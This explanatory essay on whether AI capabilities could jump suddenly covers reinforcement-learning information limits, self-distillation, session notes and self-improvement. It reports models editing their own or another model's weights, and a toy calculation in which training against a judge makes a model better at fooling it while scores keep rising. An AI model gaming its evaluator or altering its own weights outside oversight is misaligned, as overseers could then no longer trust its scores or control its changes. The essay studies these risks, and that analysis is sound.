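A pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit, when the two outcomes are equally likely, and an expected verdict carries almost none. A rollout of 10,000 tokens with one verdict therefore provides at most a ten-thousandth of a bit per token. If each token of a human document carried two bits that the model could not have predicted, a document of the same length would provide 20,000 bits, although many of them would concern word choice rather than anything worth knowing.

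Developers often train a model by having it attempt each problem several times and strengthening whatever led to better results than the average for that group of attempts. If all the attempts get the same score, none is better than the average, so the weights don't change. The table shows how this works for groups of eight, the size Cook and colleagues used.

| Chance of passing | Bits per rollout | Bits per group of eight | Chance that all eight get the same verdict |
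|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 8 | 0.8% |
| 10% | 0.47 | 3.8 | 43% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.65 | 92% |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 99% |

On a problem that the model solves once in a hundred attempts, it will usually write 80,000 tokens and learn nothing. Over a million rollouts, each with an even chance of success, it would write ten billion tokens and gain at most 125 kilobytes of information, about as much as 20,000 words of plain text. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, makes a similar estimate of about one bit per rollout. It reports that reinforcement learning worked as well when it adjusted only a very small set of added weights as when it adjusted the whole model, which makes sense if there is so little to store.

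The bit count limits how much information about the world a model can get from its rewards, but not how much it can improve. For example, a model might have two methods for solving equations, one sound and one subtly wrong, and choose between them at random. A single verdict can make it more likely to use the sound method, which helps with every equation it solves afterwards. The model already had the method, so the verdict only had to select it. In the same way, 20 yes-or-no answers can pick out one option from a million.

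A model can also gain knowledge by computing. A proof follows from its axioms, so finding one requires work but no new information. Lampinen and colleagues make the same point about the inferences they added, which spelled out what the documents already implied.

In the experiment with reversed stages, Cook and colleagues got their best results when the practice took the form of reinforcement learning, with three possible rewards for each attempt. Their published settings imply about 120,000 rollouts, whose rewards could have carried at most 190,000 bits, or 24 kilobytes. That was enough to improve the model's performance on programs it had read but never practised. Whether reinforcement learning can also create new abilities, rather than only select among existing ones, is a separate question.

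The verdict is also wasteful because it doesn't identify which of the 10,000 tokens contributed to the result. When an attempt fails, training makes the good steps in it less likely along with the bad ones. Developers can reduce this waste by grading each step separately, which also provides more than one bit of information.

### A child's words and a model's

People seem to learn language from far less material. A child who hears 20,000 words a day has heard about 130 million by the age of 18. By the last point that Chang and colleagues tested, OLMo had been trained on 1.5 trillion tokens. If a token averages three-quarters of a word, that is about 1.1 trillion words, or about 8,600 times as many as the child has heard.

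The comparison is unfair to the model. A child also sees, touches things and asks questions, and starts with a brain that evolution has shaped for learning. The model also learns many languages and much technical detail that no 18-year-old knows. The gap would be much smaller if we divided the number of words each learner takes in by how much it ends up knowing, but nobody has a good way to calculate this. The word counts mostly show that there is room for improvement, but not how much.

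Taken at face value, though, a factor of 8,600 is close to the one in Pope's example, in which culture passed on one part in 10,000 of what people learned. Pope argues that AI training has no gap of that size. The training text is also still available, so a developer who found a learning method as efficient as a child's could apply it to all of that text within one training run. In that respect, the text fits the definition of an overhang better than the learning of dead generations did.

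### One large gap or many small ones

Byrnes made a related case in the comments under Pope's essay. He asked readers to imagine spending a week trying to come up with a good AI experiment. They could read papers from the field in random order, at exactly one second per word, or they could follow promising leads, stop to think and reread whatever confused them. He considers it obvious that the second approach would produce far more progress, and current pre-training resembles the first. If somebody found a way for models to learn in the second way, he expects abilities could rise very quickly.

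The commenter who answered him agreed that brains learn much more efficiently than current models, and that better methods than the brain's are probably possible. The commenter also accepted that the result would be explosive if models suddenly learned as efficiently as people while keeping their larger memories and reading for the equivalent of hundreds of thousands of years. But the commenter did not expect this to happen suddenly. The lack of self-directed study is only one of deep learning's many inefficiencies. Researchers have been reducing them bit by bit, and the commenter saw no reason why this one should disappear all at once.

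Another participant suggested that once a model understands enough about good reasoning to tell which texts are reliable and how ideas fit together, everything it has read might suddenly become more useful. The reply was that developers can already use models to select and write training data for the next ones. If they do this at every stage, much of the benefit will arrive before a model reaches any such threshold.

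The number of gaps matters because it limits how much a single breakthrough can gain. If an 8,600-fold shortfall has one cause, removing that cause gives an 8,600-fold gain. If it is the product of five separate shortfalls of about sixfold each, fixing one of them gives only about a sixfold gain. The full gain would still come eventually, but over five discoveries.

The experiments mostly suggest that the gaps are separate, because different remedies worked for different failures. Paraphrases and larger batches slow forgetting, written-out inferences help with reversals, and practice on similar material helps a model use instructions. Each remedy requires computing or preparation, and none solves the problem completely.

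But most of these failures shrink or disappear when the information is in the context window. A model can then use a fact after a single reading, reverse it, and follow a procedure that nobody has demonstrated. A general method that takes little compute and trains into the weights what a model can already do in context would therefore close several gaps at once. This is the best reason to think that there is one large overhang after all. Its size would depend on how good the model already is in context. Gemini 1.5 Flash could hardly infer the properties of a category from a single fact even with the articles in its context window, so moving that ability into the weights would not have made it learn like a child.

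## What models work out while answering and then lose

Kulveit's test for wasted learning in AI is to explain something new to GPT-4, or get it to derive something new, then open a new chat and see whether it still knows. It doesn't, while a person would remember at least part of the lesson the next day. Pope's calculations about old training runs and experiments don't answer this point, because what a model learns in its context window never enters the training loss. This learning resembles what animals lose when they die more than anything else AI systems discard does.

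### A session as a lifetime

In this comparison, the weights correspond to the genome and a session to a lifetime. Sessions don't change the weights, just as an animal's experience doesn't change its genes, so every session starts from the same weights. Unless software carries notes from one session to the next, everything the model worked out in a session is lost when it ends.

If we instead treat the training run as the model's lifetime, as Byrnes proposes, losing a session is more like forgetting a thought than like dying. People also forget most of what passes through their working memory. But unlike a model with frozen weights, a brain moves some of it into long-term memory, often without effort.

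Reinforcement learning repeats the pattern inside training, where each rollout is like a short lifetime. One reader of Pope's essay later asked whether very long chains of reasoning on hard problems now come close to meeting his conditions for a sharp left turn. Another reader noted that gradient descent can adjust the weights to the text a model wrote on the way to its answer, whereas evolution can't copy what an animal saw into its offspring's genes. The same reader added that the next rollout starts from trained weights, not from scratch.

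The end of a session differs from a death because a session consists of text, which a company can store whole and train on months later. The same model can even resume the session by rereading the transcript. Nobody can do either with a dead brain, so human culture could save only what people learned after it began. A company with years of transcripts could in principle also recover what models worked out in past sessions, if it had permission to use them. That might make the release more sudden than the human one.

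In-context learning and gradient descent are also closer in strength than brains and genomes are. Pope's calculation for humans depends on brains learning vastly faster than genomes. In the comments under his essay, he put in-context learning and gradient descent within about a factor of ten of each other, and added that they are useful for different things. A pure language model can classify images only very badly from a few examples in its prompt, while direct training can make it good at the task. In-context learning has a bigger advantage for single facts, because a model can use a fact in its context window after one reading, so Pope's estimate fits broad skills better than single facts.

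### How much text the sessions contain

One commenter defended Pope by arguing that training uses vastly more computing than answering questions, so saving all in-context learning would not create a process stronger than gradient descent. Newer spending figures make that premise doubtful. By the Tom's Hardware estimate, at most $3.04 billion of Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to serving customers. If final training runs took 9.6% of the rest, as at OpenAI in 2024, they cost about $570 million, and customers' sessions may have cost more than five times as much.

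The difference is larger in tokens. Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as reading or writing one when the model is in use, because training also calculates the gradient. At equal efficiency, customers' sessions would have contained about 16 times as many tokens as the final runs, or as many every 11 days as in all the final runs of the half-year. If final runs took 22.6% of research compute, as at MiniMax, the ratio would be about seven to one.

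This estimate is rough. Customers often use models smaller than a company's largest, which raises the token count, but chips tend to run less efficiently when answering requests than during training, which lowers it.

Most of those tokens can't contain anything new, because a model in use reads documents that exist elsewhere and answers many questions from what its weights already contain. Some new information, such as a user's preferred layout for a report, is useless to anyone else. If a thousand users lead the model to the same trick, their sessions together contain only one lesson. The table shows how the possible gain depends on the share of tokens that are both new and useful, assuming each is worth as much as a token of training data.

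| Share of session text that is new and useful | Amount, relative to the final runs | Possible gain from saving it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16 times | 17-fold |
| 10% | 1.6 times | 2.6-fold |
| 1% | 0.16 times | 1.16-fold |
| 0.1% | 0.016 times | 1.016-fold |

Pope estimates that human culture outpaces genetic evolution by a factor of about 100,000. The true share is a guess, but even the impossible top row is far below that factor. Stored transcripts from earlier years would make little difference while use is growing fast. If use grew fivefold a year, all earlier years together would add only a quarter to the current year's sessions.

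The assumption about value is the weakest part. A session in which a model works out how to fix difficult software may teach more than a thousand pages of ordinary web text. If 1% of session text is new, a hundredfold gain would require each of those tokens to be worth about 600 tokens of training data. That seems unlikely on average, though not for the best sessions. The table also covers only one hand-over. If later sessions could build on earlier ones, the gain might keep growing, as it has in human culture. Experiments with saved lessons are the best available evidence on whether this happens.

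### Notes for the next session

The simplest way to save a lesson is to write it down. In *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) left models' weights unchanged but had them keep notes as they worked through a series of test questions. After each question, the model judged its own answer without being told whether it was right, then added, corrected or deleted notes. In another version, the model looked up the three most similar earlier questions and its answers to them, then updated its notes before answering.

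The researchers also ran each model with nearly the same instructions but no notes, which separates the effect of memory from the effect of better prompting. The last column of the table gives the better result of the two versions with memory. In the Game of 24, the player combines four given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals 24. AIME is a hard mathematics competition for American high-school students, and GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult science questions.

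| Test | Model | Plain prompt | Better instructions, no memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | GPT-4o | 10.0% | 19.0% | 99.0% |
| Game of 24 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.0% | 10.0% | 14.0% |
| Balancing equations | GPT-4o | 50.0% | 88.0% | 100% |
| Balancing equations | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 44.8% | 56.4% | 100% |
| AIME 2020–24 | GPT-4o | 9.8% | 24.1% | 24.8% |
| AIME 2020–24 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.7% | 30.1% | 40.6% |
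| GPQA Diamond | GPT-4o | 57.1% | 57.1% | 58.1% |
| GPQA Diamond | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.6% | 60.1% | 68.7% |

GPT-4o's leap in the Game of 24 looks like a small sharp left turn. Early in the series, the model found that a short Python program could try every combination of the numbers. It saved the program in its notes and reused it from then on. Without memory, GPT-4o scored 19%. Claude had the same kind of memory but kept doing the arithmetic without a program, and scored 14%. The leap therefore required both a discovery, as in Kulveit's account of human history, and a way to keep it, as in Pope's.

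It also shows how little there may be to learn from a large number of sessions. GPT-4o learned essentially one lesson from a hundred puzzles, and after that it had almost nothing left to gain. On GPQA Diamond, by contrast, Claude's running score rose steadily as its notes filled with useful facts, but by the end memory had added only about nine points.

Some of the other gains came less from memory. On the AIME questions from 2020 to 2024, Claude improved by 34 points, but 23 came from better instructions alone. For GPT-4o, memory added less than one point. On a set of engineering questions, GPT-4o did slightly worse with notes than with the plain prompt.

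A complete record was a poor substitute for selective notes. When Suzgun and colleagues put all earlier questions and answers into the context window, Claude got 26.7% of the 2024 AIME questions right, compared with 50% when it kept selective notes. GPT-4o got 13.3% with the full history, down from 20% with the plain prompt. So even if a company stores every transcript, the lessons still have to be picked out before it has saved what its models learned.

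Notes can also lose information. When a model had to rewrite long notes, it sometimes replaced the previous content with a remark that the content was preserved. Bad advice in the notes could spoil the answers to similar questions. Smaller models benefited less because they produced too few good solutions to save. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which reason at length before they answer, showed small or inconsistent gains, and Suzgun and colleagues found their solutions far too long-winded to make good notes.

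Later systems divide the work more carefully. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) uses a fixed routine in which a system attempts a task, reflects on the attempt and then edits its notes. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) lets the routine evolve, with one part of the system revising the instructions for taking notes and another part following them. Its notes ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens, depending on the task. It reached a higher training accuracy than the fixed routine with 4.8 times fewer rollouts. This is fast progress for a paper published about three months after the earlier one, but it came from a better method of taking notes, not from a backlog of old sessions.

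### Whether a lesson has to reach the weights

Byrnes doubts that anything in the context window can replace a change to the weights. In the comments under Pope's essay, he pointed out that after a week of looking for a research idea, he is permanently smarter than he was before. He likewise believes that nothing a person could see or hear in ten minutes would give them a deep understanding of chemistry from scratch, even if many clones of that person worked together.

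The commenter he was debating replied that what a model does while answering can usually be distilled into its weights fairly easily, and expected the same here, except possibly for learning how to learn. The commenter was also not convinced that looking things up and reasoning step by step would mostly solve the problem. Both thought the weights mattered, but they disagreed about how hard it would be to get the lessons into them.

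The reply also changes what Byrnes's chemistry example can show. Ten minutes may be too short for a person to understand chemistry, but a developer can save what a model worked out in one session, train the model on it, and start the next session from there. This process fails if each round loses too much of what the model worked out or damages what it already knew, and researchers have since measured both.

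### Training a model on its own notes

Context distillation is an older form of this idea. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes versions from 2022 in which the same model is both teacher and student. The teacher has extra text in its context, and the student trains on the teacher's answers until it behaves as though it had the text too. The extra text was usually fixed, such as examples or guidelines for behaviour, so these versions mainly saved space in the prompt.

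Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, had a model write training material for itself. Their method, called SEAL, works as follows:

1. The model reads a short passage and writes a list of its implications.
2. A program fine-tunes a copy of the model on the list.
3. The copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The program repeats this with several lists for each passage and trains the model to write more like the list that produced the best scores.

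Steps 1 and 2 are enough to save a lesson. Steps 3 and 4 teach the model to write lessons that training can store in its weights, which is a modest kind of learning to learn. The table shows the share of questions that a seven-billion-weight model then answered correctly.

| Training material | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% | 32.2% |
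| The passage and the model's own implications | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and implications by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

After two rounds of practice, the small model wrote better training material for itself than the larger GPT-4.1 did. Further rounds helped less and less. Zweiger and colleagues chose passages that the model could fully understand in context, so most of what it understood was still not stored in its weights. Even if it could answer only 90% of the questions with the passage in context, SEAL closed just a quarter of the gap between that score and the model's score without the passage before training.

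Training on new passages also gradually lowered the model's scores on earlier ones, although the scores didn't collapse. Testing a single list took 30 to 45 seconds because the program had to fine-tune and test a whole model each time. Two rounds with 50 passages and five lists per passage would take about four to six hours if the tests ran one after another. Each passage also needed a set of questions with known answers, which ordinary conversations don't include. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) lets the model write its own templates for the training material, whereas people designed the template SEAL used.

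Zweiger and colleagues also tried test-time training, which temporarily adjusts a model's weights for each problem. They used puzzles from ARC, in which the solver has to infer from a few examples the rule that turns one grid of coloured squares into another. A model with one billion weights solved none of the chosen puzzles from the examples in its context window. When it chose its own training settings for each puzzle, 20% of its attempts led to a correct answer, and practice in choosing the settings raised this to 72.5%. Settings chosen by people achieved 100%. The result rests on 40 attempts at eight puzzles, which the researchers had selected because the model could solve them with the right settings. What the model learns about one puzzle also doesn't carry over to the next, so only its skill in choosing settings lasts.

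### Nearly everything in the context

Shenfeld and colleagues got much more across by making the student do the writing. The student answers a question without help. At every token of its answer, a program compares the student's probabilities for the next token with those of the teacher, which has a worked example or the relevant article in its context window. The program then changes the student's weights to bring the two sets of probabilities closer. The distance between them is:

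distance = sum over all possible tokens of p × log(p ÷ q)

Here p is the student's probability for a token and q is the teacher's. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the student gives the right one a probability of 10% while the teacher gives it 90%. With natural logarithms, the distance is 1.76. It falls to 0.51 when the student reaches 50%, and to zero at 90%. In practice, the method worked best with p and q swapped. Either way, the student gets a correction at every token, which gives it far more information than a single pass-or-fail verdict at the end. It also practises on its own mistakes, which it would never see if it only copied the teacher's answers.

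The researchers tested this on new facts using Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, after the model's training data ended. They counted an answer as correct only if every detail was right. They also asked indirect questions, such as which countries needed international humanitarian aid that year.

| Method | Direct questions | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0% | 0% |
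| Training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Training on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| No training, right article in context | 91% | 100% |

Self-distillation moved almost everything the model could do with an article into its weights, while training on the articles alone moved about a tenth of it. For facts like these, the commenter who expected distillation to be straightforward was largely right, but it took three more years. It also required preparing questions and answers about five times as long as the articles, and used about 2.5 times as much computing as ordinary fine-tuning.

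It also worked for skills. A model learned in turn to use software tools, answer chemistry questions and reason about medical cases, and it kept each skill while learning the next. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model lost earlier skills as it learned new ones. But three skills is a short sequence, and Shenfeld and colleagues report that some loss of older abilities remains. The student also picked up odd habits from its teacher, such as sometimes beginning an answer with "Based on the text..." when it had no text. The researchers stopped this by leaving the first few tokens out of the training.

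The most suggestive result is that self-distillation improved relative to ordinary fine-tuning as models got larger. On the chemistry questions, it did worse in a model with three billion weights, four points better with seven billion, and seven points better with 14 billion. Larger models learn more from their context, which makes them better teachers in self-distillation. In the earlier model of human culture, knowledge grew without limit once existing knowledge helped enough in passing on more. Self-distillation has a similar feedback, but three model sizes on a single test are too few to show how strong it is.

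### A released stock or ordinary improvement

If sessions held a large stock of lost learning, a system that began to save it should keep improving as sessions accumulated, and in many subjects at once. The published gains look more like ordinary improvements. Each is large on some tasks and small on others, and each has an obvious limit. Notes stop producing further gains once they contain the useful trick, and a student in self-distillation can't learn more from an article than its teacher can get out of it. But none of these experiments ran long enough to rule out slow compounding.

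The computing required is another reason to expect a gradual release. In the test with new facts, self-distillation used five times as much text as the articles contained, and training on that text took 2.5 times the usual computing. Saving a text this way therefore takes at least 12 times as much computing as training on it once. By the earlier estimate, absorbing all of Anthropic's customer sessions would take about 200 times as much computing as its final runs. Absorbing the best 1% would still take about twice as much as the final runs, even if finding that 1% took no computing. Better methods will lower these figures, but until then developers have a reason to start with the most valuable lessons and leave the rest.

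Many groups are also working on the problem. *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026), a paper on how models could consolidate their memories, cites about a dozen works on self-distillation. They apply it to long contexts, code, safety training and reasoning in several languages, and one is about why it sometimes makes reasoning worse. If each group improves the channel a little, much of the stock will be gone before anyone builds a channel that works for everything.

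The strongest reason for doubt is that none of these experiments tested the case Kulveit described. The models learned from selected articles, expert examples or questions with known answers. Shenfeld and colleagues leave learning from user conversations to future work. In a conversation, the user or the model may be wrong, and the error often goes unnoticed. A method that could reliably tell good lessons from bad ones would let models learn from much more text than any of these studies used, but nobody yet knows what that text contains.

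### The position in late 2026

Companies have begun to sell services that train models on feedback from their use. Inc. Russia reports that Trajectory, a start-up with 18 employees, raised $45 million at a valuation of $300 million. Its customers connect an openly available model to their own software and collect feedback on its work, and the platform retrains the model automatically. Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, uses it to teach models the finer points of analysing contracts. This kind of business recovers learning that would otherwise be lost, but the improvements stay in each customer's specialised model and don't reach a general model that everyone uses unless the companies agree to share them.

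Other researchers have tried to skip training. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains*, Rikiya Takehi of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and his collaborators reported on 2 November 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had repaired a known fault in a small language model by editing its weights directly. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) adds that Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and that the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. An edit that small can hardly have taught the model that much mathematics. More likely, the model already had the ability and the fault had blocked it. That would be a real overhang, though a small one created by somebody's mistake. Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford who was not involved in the work, thinks Astra could probably do this only because its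 training data described similar earlier experiments by people.

Two weeks later, Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and nine co-authors reported that a model with 27 billion weights had edited those weights. In each session, the model received its weights, some graded answers to practice problems and a Python workspace without training tools. It could test an edit up to 20 times before submitting or withdrawing it. In the main series of eight sessions, it submitted three edits and withdrew five. The best edit raised its accuracy on new mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, another raised it by 4 points, and the third made no significant difference. Three smaller versions of the model either made no edits or made harmful ones. The Rio Times had found no independent replication by 26 November. Each session began from the original weights, so no edit built on an earlier one.

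## Whether learning stops where the training data stop

Saving what a model worked out in a session can preserve only what the model has already learned. A model could also improve by generating new training data, which Pope's arithmetic about lost learning does not limit. If a model could write its own training examples and select the good ones, its abilities might jump even if gradient descent had wasted nothing.

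### Wider abilities and wider data

Pope attributes human versatility to the long effort, including science, to collect and improve what people learn from, and not to a small change in the design of the brain. On this account, human history gives no reason to expect a sudden gain in generality without a matching extension of the training data. He expects the same limit to apply to a model that refines its own data. It would be hard for such a model to become competent in a new field without gathering data from that field, just as it is hard to develop a scientific theory far without experiments.

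One commenter wanted Pope to hedge the historical part, since no observation rules out changes to the brain as a cause of human versatility. The claim about experiments is easier to defend, as another commenter's example shows. Suppose a person takes a week to design an experiment that has a 50% chance of success, while an AI takes an hour to design one with a 75% chance. If the experiment runs for three weeks, the AI gets only about twice as many successes per day as the person. If it runs for an hour, the AI gets about 127 times as many. Experiments therefore limit the AI's advantage more in fields where results take weeks to arrive than in fields where a computer can produce them quickly.

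### Generate, score and retrain

Pope's condition for self-improvement concerns judgement. A model can learn from its own outputs in a given field only if it is better at telling good ones from bad ones than at producing good ones. The cycle he describes, in which a developer samples outputs, scores them and trains the next model on the best, then raises the share of good outputs each time. A simple version of the arithmetic is:

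new odds of a right answer = old odds × (share of right answers accepted ÷ share of wrong answers accepted)

Suppose a model is right 10% of the time, and the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. The odds of a right answer start at 1 to 9. If the retrained model reproduces the mix of answers that passed, the odds grow 4.5-fold each round, and after three rounds the model is right 91% of the time.

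Real judges are worse at catching some errors than others. The second column of the table covers the simple case. In the third and fourth columns, 2% of the original answers are wrong but persuasive. The judge accepts these as often as right answers in the third column, and slightly more often (99% of the time) in the fourth.

| Rounds | Right answers, no persuasive errors | Persuasive errors pass as often as right answers | Persuasive errors pass more often |
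|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 33% | 32% | 31% |
| 3 | 91% | 77% | 73% |
| 5 | 99.5% | 83% | 75% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 83% | 66% |
| 30 | Over 99.9% | 83% | 22% |

The last column shows how scores can stop tracking real quality, as Pope expects in most fields. Further training then makes the model better at fooling the judge. A developer who looked only at the scores would see steady improvement.

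The arithmetic also supports a correction by Mowshowitz, who thinks judging need not be easier than producing, as long as something can tell useful outputs from useless ones at all. A judge that accepts 21% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones would still take the model from 10% right to 90% in about 90 rounds. Mowshowitz adds that the judge can be a different system from the model, and that each new model may inherit and amplify the judge's flaws.

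In the table, the judge stays fixed. Pope allows that a model's judgement might improve as its outputs do, but he doesn't say how far this could go. Byrnes disagrees with him mainly on this point.

### Byrnes's three ingredients

Byrnes imagines a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with paper and pens. They come out knowing more mathematics, though nobody gave them new training data. He calls this autonomous learning, and his AI example is AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero could do this because it could always determine who had won from the rules of chess.

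In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Byrnes breaks this kind of progress into three ingredients. People have to generate ideas and pass them on, select the ones that work, and keep building new ideas on those they selected. Natural selection has the same three parts, with genetic variants in place of ideas. Byrnes says that Pope's essay leaves out the last two ingredients and deals at length with the first, where Pope argues that humans pass on far more than other animals and that language models resemble humans in this respect.

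The charge fits the essay better than it fits Pope's later comments, where the judge does the selecting and each round of training builds on the last. Byrnes adds that human judgement improves over time, even when nothing outside checks it. People who spend years on mathematics get better at sensing which ideas are plausible and important, and they built the subject without proof assistants, programs such as Lean that check every step of a formal proof. Byrnes compares this sense to an internal loss function, because a person can feel for years that an explanation is unsatisfying and then recognise a better one at once. He cites Alexander Grothendieck, who described himself as clumsy beside quicker colleagues and went on to rebuild large parts of modern mathematics.

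Byrnes also thinks Pope gives experiments too much credit. He says research needs new evidence, but judgement drives and directs it, because researchers must decide which measurements to make and what the results mean. Some scientists make far more lasting progress per measurement than others. In his own field, neuroscience, he often finds that the data he needs are already in published papers but nobody has analysed them properly. If he is right, we can't estimate how far an AI has gone beyond human knowledge by counting its experiments.

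Byrnes anticipates a cynical reply, that the fields without outside checks, such as moral philosophy and military strategy, are exactly the ones that have made little progress in 50 years. He finds some truth in this but thinks it is much too strong. One weakness in his best example, mathematics, is that mathematicians without proof assistants could still check each other's proofs line by line, and checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. Pope had already cited mathematics as a field with this gap between checking and finding. Byrnes's case is stronger for the parts of mathematics that no proof can settle, such as which definitions to adopt and which questions to pursue.

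Gradual improvement in judgement could still produce a sudden change. Suppose that each unnoticed error in a body of knowledge leads to a tenth of a new error per round of work, and that review then removes a fixed share of all the errors. If review removes 5%, the number of errors grows by 4.5% a round, and after 100 rounds there are about 80 times as many. If it removes 15%, the errors almost disappear. A learner whose judgement improved smoothly past the threshold, at about 9%, would stop accumulating errors and could build on its own results. This is a toy calculation, but it shows how a jump could occur without any stock of lost learning, a possibility that Pope's argument does not cover.

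Commenters on Pope's essay disagreed about how fast such a transition would be. Byrnes noted that AlphaZero was one of the first systems of its kind to work and reached superhuman play within days. He expected a method that did the same for language models to help in every field at once. Another commenter, who expected gradual progress, replied that developers had put little effort into autonomous learning because human text was plentiful and taught models more per unit of computing. This commenter guessed, without much confidence, that autonomous learning would need less than 100 times as much computing for the same result, and perhaps only five times as much. If compute grew fivefold each year, developers would make up even a hundredfold difference in about three years, so they could shift gradually from human text to autonomous learning.

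Byrnes has since said he would bet on something more gradual than a single training run. He also distinguishes autonomous learning from AI systems that do AI research. Humans went from stone tools to nuclear weapons with essentially the same brains, so their progress did not depend on redesigning the learner.

In early 2025, Byrnes thought that public models did not have all the ingredients. He accepted that a chatbot can often tell whether an idea is plausible. But when a person realises that a belief makes no sense, they drop it for good, and when a scientific community does so, the next edition of the textbook leaves it out. A model's correction usually lasted only until the session ended. Since then, methods that move lessons from the context window into the weights have begun to supply this missing ingredient, though mostly with material that people had already checked.

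### A better reader of the same books

A jump might not need new data if models make poor use of the text they have. Some writers call this possibility *culture overhang*. It differs from Pope's overhang because human culture has already saved the learning, and a model only has to make better use of it.

Participants in an online discussion, *is there a culture overhang*, drew opposite conclusions from the idea. One argued that people have shaped culture over many generations to be easy for humans to learn, pass on and recombine. An AI that learns somewhat as humans do would benefit from that preparation and quickly reach the limits of human knowledge. Beyond those limits it would have no such help, so its progress would slow. This is close to Pope's view that abilities stop spreading where the data stop.

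Another participant thought that a culture overhang makes a very fast rise more likely. GPT-3 could read a book by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman without then looking for biases in its own reasoning, and it probably could not tell a good writer on evolution from a merely fluent one. The participant expected something to "click" at some level of learning ability, after which a model could find the best ideas in everything it had read and develop them further.

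The same writer imagined copying a 12-year-old's mind into a computer many times and giving the copies a thousand years of subjective time to read the whole internet. The writer doubted that they would produce anything useful. Copies of the same person at 19 would probably fail too, but they would have some chance of producing something extremely useful, because they might be mature enough to plan their reading and divide up the work. On this view, a small difference in learning ability compounds, because a slightly better reader chooses better books and learns more from each.

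Compounding of this kind turns a small difference in starting ability into a large difference in the final result, but it doesn't show that the ability itself arrives suddenly. GPT-3 is also an old example. Later models can explain what is wrong with an argument and compare two accounts of a subject. They acquired this skill over several generations, and there was no single moment when everything they had read became useful. Pope's critics could answer that models haven't yet reached the decisive level, and nobody can rule that out.

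The participants raised two further points about the size of the stock. One was a thought experiment about a world in 1500 where people had recorded and labelled everything they did for thousands of years. An AI trained there would have enormous amounts of data but little science, so the number of words is a poor guide to how much a better reader could gain. The other was that centuries of competition may have used up most of the ideas that give anyone a great advantage. But Byrnes's experience with badly analysed papers suggests that a good deal remains in the published record for anyone able to see it.

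### One attempt or a hundred

Reinforcement learning on problems with known answers tests more directly whether models can go beyond their training data. The reward for each attempt carries so little information that most of the ability must come from either the original model or the computation used in the search.

To tell these apart, researchers use a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then:

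pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A test's score is the average over its problems. Suppose a test has ten problems, and the original or "base" model solves each of seven 30% of the time and each of the other three 2% of the time. After reinforcement learning, the model solves each of the seven 90% of the time but no longer uses the unusual approach that sometimes worked on the other three.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
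|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.6% | 63% |
| 10 | 73.5% | 70% |
| 100 | 96% | 70% |

The trained model looks three times as capable as the base model when each gets one attempt per problem, but the base model solves more of the problems when each gets 100. This is because training made the model's answers more reliable and less varied.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found this pattern in several families of models, with several training algorithms, on tests of mathematics, programming and reasoning about images. The trained models scored higher than their base models when k was small and lower when k was large. The researchers also measured how likely the base models were to generate the trained models' solutions, and concluded that the base models could already have produced them. Distillation from a stronger teacher, however, did add new ways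 of reasoning. Both findings are consistent with Pope's view, since training extended what the models could do when it brought in new data, but not when it only judged their answers.

A right answer among hundreds of attempts doesn't always reflect sound reasoning, so a high score at large k calls for some caution. For example, answers in the AIME mathematics competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,000 times would have a 63% chance of hitting the right one at least once.

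The gap between a model's score with one attempt and its score with many is also a modest overhang. In the example, the base model scores 21.6% with one attempt and 96% with 100, so training it to solve on the first attempt every problem it can solve in 100 would raise its one-attempt score only about fourfold. A developer who has a checker can get most of this benefit without any training, by sampling 100 attempts and keeping one that passes. Reliability on the first attempt matters much more when there is no checker, because nobody knows which of the 100 attempts to keep.

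Longer training gave a different result. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems, including mathematics, science, code and logic puzzles. On some tasks, the trained model solved problems that its base model never solved, even with the most attempts tested. The range of problems the model could solve grew most where the base model was weak. On mathematics problems that the base model already handled well, the range sometimes shrank, as in the earlier study.

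The two results conflict less than they seem to. Base models have already seen much school and competition mathematics, so reinforcement learning on those problems mostly selects among methods the models know, while unfamiliar puzzles leave more to discover. Neither study can show that a base model could never solve a problem. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a solution, 256 attempts will produce one in only about 1 of every 4,000 tests, so a researcher will almost always record a complete failure. Training that raised the chance to 50% would in practice give the model a new ability, even though the base model could in principle have written the same text.

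Training can reach such rare solutions in stages. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can expand a model's reasoning capacity, and credits a curriculum that orders training so that easier work prepares the model for harder work. It cites an earlier method by Amani, Lotfi and colleagues that reveals part of a worked solution and adapts how much it reveals.

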